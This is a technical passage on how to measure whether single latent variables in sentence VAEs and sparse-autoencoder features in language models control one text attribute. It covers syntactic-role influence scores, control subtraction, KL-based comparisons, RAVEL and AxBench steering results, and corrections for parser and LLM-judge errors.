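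Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2021), in *Towards Unsupervised Content Disentanglement in Sentence Representations via Syntactic Roles*, compare grammatical roles. Their model, the Attention-Driven VAE (ADVAE), divides the latent vector into four or eight blocks. Its encoder uses attention to fill each block from the words most relevant to it, and its decoder attends to the blocks much as a translation model attends to the words of a foreign sentence. They trained it on 90,000 short, regular English sentences from the SNLI dataset and then measured the effect of each block:

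1. Draw 2,000 latent vectors from the prior and decode each one greedily.
2. For every vector and every block, draw a new value for that block, keep the rest, and decode again.
3. Parse both sentences and extract the verb, the subject, the direct object and the prepositional object.
4. For each role, compute the share of pairs in which its words differ.

In symbols, the influence of block $i$ on role $r$ is

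$$\Gamma_{ri} = \frac{1}{T_{ri}}\sum_{l=1}^{T_{ri}} \mathbf{1}\{\rho_r(s^{(l)}) \neq \rho_r(\tilde s^{(li)})\},$$

where $s^{(l)}$ is an original sentence, $\tilde s^{(li)}$ is the same sentence after the change to block $i$, and $\rho_r$ extracts the words that fill role $r$. $T_{ri}$ counts the pairs in which both sentences have that role.

Two numbers summarise the results. For each role, one takes the influence of the strongest block minus that of the runner-up, and adds up these gaps over the four roles. One also counts how many different blocks come first for at least one role. For comparison, Felhi and colleagues ran the same test on the single coordinates of an ordinary recurrent VAE. The table gives averages over five training runs:

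| Model | β | Sum of gaps | Different blocks or variables in first place | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent VAE | 0.3 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Recurrent VAE | 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| ADVAE, 4 blocks | 0.3 | 0.68 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
| ADVAE, 4 blocks | 0.4 | 0.81 | 3.0 | 27.9 |
| ADVAE, 8 blocks | 0.3 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| ADVAE, 8 blocks | 0.4 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 27.3 |

The recurrent VAE with β = 0.4 has by far the largest gaps, yet it separates the roles worst. Its KL term of 1.2 nats suggests that it had nearly collapsed. If one variable changes most of the sentence and the others change almost nothing, the gaps between that variable and the next are wide. The mutual information gap has the same weakness, so it is also necessary to count how many different variables have the largest effect on at least one role. In the ADVAE that Felhi and colleagues examine in detail, one block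 controls the verb, another the subject, and a third both kinds of object.

This comparison is between a block of 192 numbers in the four-block ADVAE and a single coordinate in the recurrent VAE. Felhi and colleagues argue that it favours the recurrent VAE, because several roles fit more easily into a block than into a single coordinate. Their argument is reasonable for the count of separated roles, but the result doesn't show that any single coordinate of an ADVAE controls a role.

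The formula also excludes pairs in which a role appears or disappears, on the grounds that the verb decides whether a sentence has an object. In a separate count, the verb's block added or removed objects more often than any other block, a side effect that $\Gamma$ doesn't measure. And because the base vectors come from the prior, some base sentences are already odd, such as "the police are running in a strategy".

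Greedy decoding rules out random changes, but the decoder still adjusts other words to suit the new one. When Felhi and colleagues resampled the subject of "people are sitting on the beach", they got "a young man is sitting on the beach". The measure counts main verbs but not auxiliaries, so it rightly ignores the change from "are" to "is". But resampling the subject of "a man is playing with his dog" gave "a boy is playing in the snow", and the measure counts the loss of "his dog" as an effect of the subject's block. Felhi and colleagues call these adjustments co-adaptation. They tried to reduce it with a prior in which some blocks depend on others, but the average scores fell. Felhi's thesis, *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, describes a successor model that separates the roles better.

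### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

If the decoder samples its words, some attributes will change even when the latent vector doesn't. As a control, an experimenter can decode every base vector a second time without changing it, count the attribute changes, and subtract their share from the share for each variable.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation. They assume 200 base sentences and give the percentage in which each attribute changed:

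| What changed | Tense | Subject's number | Object noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same $z$ decoded again) | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| $z_1$ | 71 | 7 | 31 |
| $z_2$ | 48 | 52 | 33 |
| $z_3$ | 5 | 6 | 29 |

After subtracting the control row, the effects are:

| Variable | Tense | Subject's number | Object noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_2$ | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| $z_3$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

$z_1$ changes only tense, $z_2$ changes both tense and number, and $z_3$ does nothing. Without the control, $z_3$ would appear to change the object in 29 per cent of sentences. With 200 base sentences, the standard error of a difference in the last column is about 4.6 points if the two shares are independent, so the 3-point difference for $z_2$ is not evidence of an effect on the object.

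The subtraction slightly understates real effects because chance variation between draws hides some of the reversals a variable causes. Suppose the variable reverses the decoder's preference on a two-valued attribute in a share $p$ of sentences, and two draws from the same $z$ disagree in a share $q$. The observed share of changes is $p + q - 2pq$, and subtracting $q$ leaves $p(1-2q)$. For $z_2$ and number, the 46 points correspond to a true share of about 52 per cent.

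The table doesn't show whether $z_2$ changes tense and number in the same sentences or in different ones, so the researcher should count the sentences in which both changed. The table also can't show whether $z_2$ affected a word directly or by changing an earlier word.

A more precise control reuses the same randomness before and after a change. DCTC uses Gumbel noise for its discrete variables, and the same kind of noise can be used to sample a word exactly, by adding a separate noise value to each word's log-probability and taking the word with the largest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) explains that one can record this noise, change the model's input and replay the same noise. Suppose that "was" has probability 0.9 before a change and 0.7 after it, with "is" as the only alternative. If the draws before and after the change are independent, the word differs 34 per cent of the time, but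 two independent draws would differ 18 per cent of the time even without a change. With shared noise, the word differs 20 per cent of the time, and never if nothing has changed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this method to language models and finds that common ways of editing them have considerable unwanted side effects.

### Comparing probabilities instead of words

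One can also skip the choice of words and compare the decoder's probabilities directly. For two neighbouring points $z$ and $z'$ on a row, the divergence between their distributions over whole sentences is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|z)\,\|\,p(x|z')\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|z)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_t|x_{<t},z)\,\|\,p(x_t|x_{<t},z')\big).$$

To estimate it, sample sentences at $z$, feed each one word by word to the decoder under both latent vectors, and add up the differences between the two next-word distributions. In the example with "was" and "is", the sum for that position is

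$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.12 \text{ nats},$$

although greedy decoding writes "was" both times.

The sum doesn't count word changes that result only from an earlier word change, because both vectors receive the same preceding words. If a variable affects only the choice between "he" and "they" at the start of a sentence, all the divergence is at the first position, however much the rest of the decoded sentence changes.

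Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling back information geometry*, supply the theory for such comparisons. Earlier work measured distances in latent space by how far the decoded image moves, which makes no sense for categories. They treat the decoder as a map from latent vectors to probability distributions and measure how far the distribution moves. The length of a path through the points $z_1, \dots, z_N$ is approximately

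$$L \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x|z_n)\,\|\,p(x|z_{n+1})\big)}.$$

Taking the square root makes the total settle at a fixed value as the researcher adds steps. Without it, the total would shrink towards zero, because halving a small step divides the divergence by four.

The same fact gives the sensitivity of the output to a single variable. If $\delta_i$ is a step of size $\varepsilon$ along variable $i$, then

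$$M_{ii} \approx \frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\delta_i)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad M_{ij} \approx \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\delta_i+\delta_j) - \mathrm{KL}(\delta_i) - \mathrm{KL}(\delta_j)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\delta)$ is the divergence caused by the step $\delta$. A variable that the decoder ignores has $M_{ii} = 0$. If two variables affect the same word choice, $M_{ij}$ is usually large, which would reveal the kind of duplication that a row-by-row reading misses. For one categorical choice, Arvanitidis and colleagues also give a symmetric distance,

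$$d(\eta,\eta') = \arccos\sum_k\sqrt{\eta_k\,\eta'_k},$$

where $\eta_k$ and $\eta'_k$ are the probabilities of word $k$. It is about 0.26 for the change from 0.9 to 0.7, on a scale that ends at 1.57 for distributions with nothing in common.

Their experiments don't include sentences. The closest is a VAE trained on which of 60 popular films each user had watched. A straight line between two users passed through profiles with no particular taste, while the shortest path under their distance kept neighbouring profiles similar. But the 60 outputs are independent of one another once $z$ is fixed, unlike the words of a sentence.

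Arvanitidis and colleagues name calibration as the largest practical problem. Shortest paths stay near the data only if the decoder becomes uncertain away from its training codes, and a text decoder may produce nonsense with high confidence in a sparse region. The full calculation is also very computationally demanding for large decoders, according to *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026), which instead approximates each variable's effect from two runs of the decoder.

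Changes in word probabilities are also a poor measure of changes in meaning. Suppose one variable lowers the probability of "film" from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises that of "movie" from 0.1 to 0.9. The divergence is 1.76 nats, but the sentence means the same. If another variable raises the probability of "not" from 0.05 to 0.5, the divergence is only 0.49 nats, although half the sentences now mean the opposite. A partial remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the words that share an attribute, such as every past-tense verb form, before computing the divergence. This gives one number per attribute and removes the difference between synonyms, but someone has to compile the word lists.

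### Swapping one attribute inside a language model

A large language model computes a vector of activations for every token at every layer, rather than a single latent vector for the sentence. Researchers look for features in these vectors that each represent one property. The question is still whether changing one feature changes only one property.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether replacing a feature's value changes one attribute without changing others, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. To test a feature that supposedly represents the continent, they run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value. They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", substitute the recorded value at the last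 token of "Paris", and check whether the answer becomes "Asia". The same substitution in "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".

The share of successful changes is the Cause score, and the share of other attributes that stay as they were is the Iso score. The final score is their average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}).$$

This is close to the definition of local control in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, because it checks both the intended change and the side effects. Recording the new value from a real sentence also avoids setting the variable to a value that no input would produce, a known risk of traversals.

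Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding features in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages for entities and prompt wordings kept out of training:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and spare the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 |

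On prompts that the model answers correctly, an intervention that does nothing has a final score of about 50, because it leaves every other attribute intact (an Iso of 100) and has a Cause near 0. Even the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above that. The sparse autoencoder scored below it, perhaps partly because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, which can disturb other attributes.

None of the supervised methods could separate certain pairs of attributes, notably country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues think these failures reflect how the model organises its knowledge, which is plausible because five methods with different training objectives failed on the same pairs.

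Later benchmarks have adopted the test. *MIB* (2025) uses the country, continent and language of cities. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask that selects which entries of a sparse autoencoder to transfer from one city to another. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a score of 0.62 for a newer autoencoder on a test of this kind. In all three, the feature may consist of many entries, so a good score doesn't show that any single entry controls one attribute.

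### How a sparse-autoencoder feature differs from a latent variable

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The encoder computes the list $a(h)$ from the activation $h$, and the decoder reconstructs the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_f a_f(h)\,w_f.$$

Each entry $a_f$ is a feature and $w_f$ is its direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few non-zero entries. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which 10 or 11 are active on a typical token.

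To steer with one feature, they set it to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels, and the activation becomes

$$h' = h + (\alpha - a_f(h))\,w_f.$$

Decoding text at increasing values of $\alpha$ is therefore a traversal of a kind, but it differs from a VAE traversal in several ways that affect how to read it:

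| | VAE latent variable | Sparse-autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | a whole sentence | one token at one layer |
| Usual value | anywhere near the prior, often −3 to 3 | zero |
| Number | tens or hundreds | often more than ten thousand |
| What training favours | codes close to a known prior | few active features |
| How one changes it | once, before decoding | again at every token |
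| What turns it into text | a decoder trained with it | the remaining layers of an existing language model |

When a researcher steers a model along a feature's direction, a range from −3 to 3 has no meaning, so the researcher varies the steering strength instead. The other features keep their values only at the layer where the researcher intervenes, because every later layer recomputes its activations from the altered vector. There are also more feature directions than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and moving along one also moves along others to some extent.

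### Steering with a single feature

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods of making a model write about a given concept. They drew the concepts from published labels of sparse-autoencoder features, taking 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they sampled ten ordinary instructions and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. They chose the strength that worked best on half the instructions and scored the method at that strength on the other half.

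A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a single 0 makes the total 0. The averages were:

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Put the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tune a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
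| Direction trained for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

As the strength rose, the answers followed their instructions less and less under every method. In later layers the concept became more prominent over roughly the whole range of strengths, while in earlier layers it became more prominent and then faded. The sentiment experiments with VAEs showed the same conflict between changing an attribute and keeping the rest of the sentence.

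Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the features' labels, which an automatic pipeline wrote and which often describe single words instead of ideas. Using the feature whose activity best detected each concept didn't help, and the score was 0.157. A feature can thus detect a concept well but control it poorly, just as an encoder can separate factors that its decoder mixes.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the labels directly by matching features to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, steering the 9-billion-parameter model with these features came close to the reference score for LoRA, though prompting was still better. Their result is compatible with the earlier one because they selected their features, while *AxBench*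 sampled from the published list. Together, the results suggest that some features control what their labels describe, but that the published labels are a poor guide to which ones do.

Neither study checks for side effects as *RAVEL* does. An answer can mention baseball, follow the instruction and read well even though its tone and facts have changed. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that steering one feature usually has side effects. It measures how consistent the direction of the effect is across contexts and how far the change spreads to other features. Feature statistics that take little compute can predict these side effects before steering, but the useful statistics differ from model to model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise examines whether a feature has comparable effects in different contexts,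 which is the old problem of the base point.

Scores used to find features can also be very poor measures of what those features do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a coefficient used to select features was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of steering, and in four sets of results it had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested. The interventions were tiny and changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1 per cent, which is too little to detect by reading decoded text.

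The same steering strength $\alpha$ can also have a small effect with one method and a large effect with another. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) therefore adjusts each method until it changes the output distribution by the same KL divergence before comparing the results. It also reuses the random numbers and subtracts an unsteered control. VAE traversals could use all three steps. Rows matched by divergence would be easier to compare than rows that all run from −3 to 3.

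### Errors made by parsers and judges

Every count of this kind depends on a parser or other annotator, which makes mistakes. If a parser gets the subject's number wrong in 5 per cent of sentences, independently each time, an unchanged attribute will appear to have changed in 9.5 per cent of sentence pairs. With sampled decoding, the control row contains the same rate of false changes, so subtracting it removes most of them. With greedy decoding, the same $z$ always gives identical text, and the parser makes identical mistakes on both copies. The control is then zero, and subtracting it leaves the errors in every other row.

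The type of text also affects the scores. Felhi and colleagues designed their extraction rules for sentences with a main verb. Yelp's restaurant reviews include sentences without one, like "terrible .", and the ADVAE's sum of gaps there was only 0.15 to 0.23. They attribute the drop partly to extraction errors and partly to the more varied sentences, but one can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. On SNLI, they repeated part of the analysis with a second parser and reached the same conclusions. Other studies could copy this check with little effort.

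For attributes that no parser covers, researchers use classifiers or general-purpose models. Barami and colleagues used vision-language models both to name the factors in a set of videos and to judge which of them changed. Such judges can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that fully matched the label's topic but got a 0 for the concept from the *AxBench* judge, and a single 0 of this kind makes the overall score 0. In a small trial, students gave some answers higher ratings than the judge did, though there was no clear sign that its scores were biased toward any one steering method.

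If a judge's error rates are known, one can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does so for judgments of whether an answer is correct, and the same calculation works for whether an attribute changed. Let $q_1$ be the share of real changes that the judge recognises and $q_0$ the share of unchanged cases that it recognises as unchanged. If the true rate of change is $\theta$, the judge reports

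$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, true rates of 60 and 10 per cent become reported rates of 66 and 36 per cent. Subtracting the control removes the constant error but leaves a difference of 30 points instead of 50. Dividing that difference by $q_0 + q_1 - 1 = 0.6$ recovers the true 50 points.

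This works only if the judge is equally reliable on altered and unaltered text, which is doubtful when a large change makes sentences ungrammatical. Suppose that $q_0$ falls to 0.6 on the altered sentences, and that the variable has no effect, so the true rate is 10 per cent in both groups. The judge then reports 45 per cent for the altered sentences and 36 for the control, and the correction turns this difference into an apparent effect of 15 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models without justification, and notes that even a modest leftover bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied results. Researchers should therefore estimate the error rates separately for the control and altered sentences, by having people label a sample of each.
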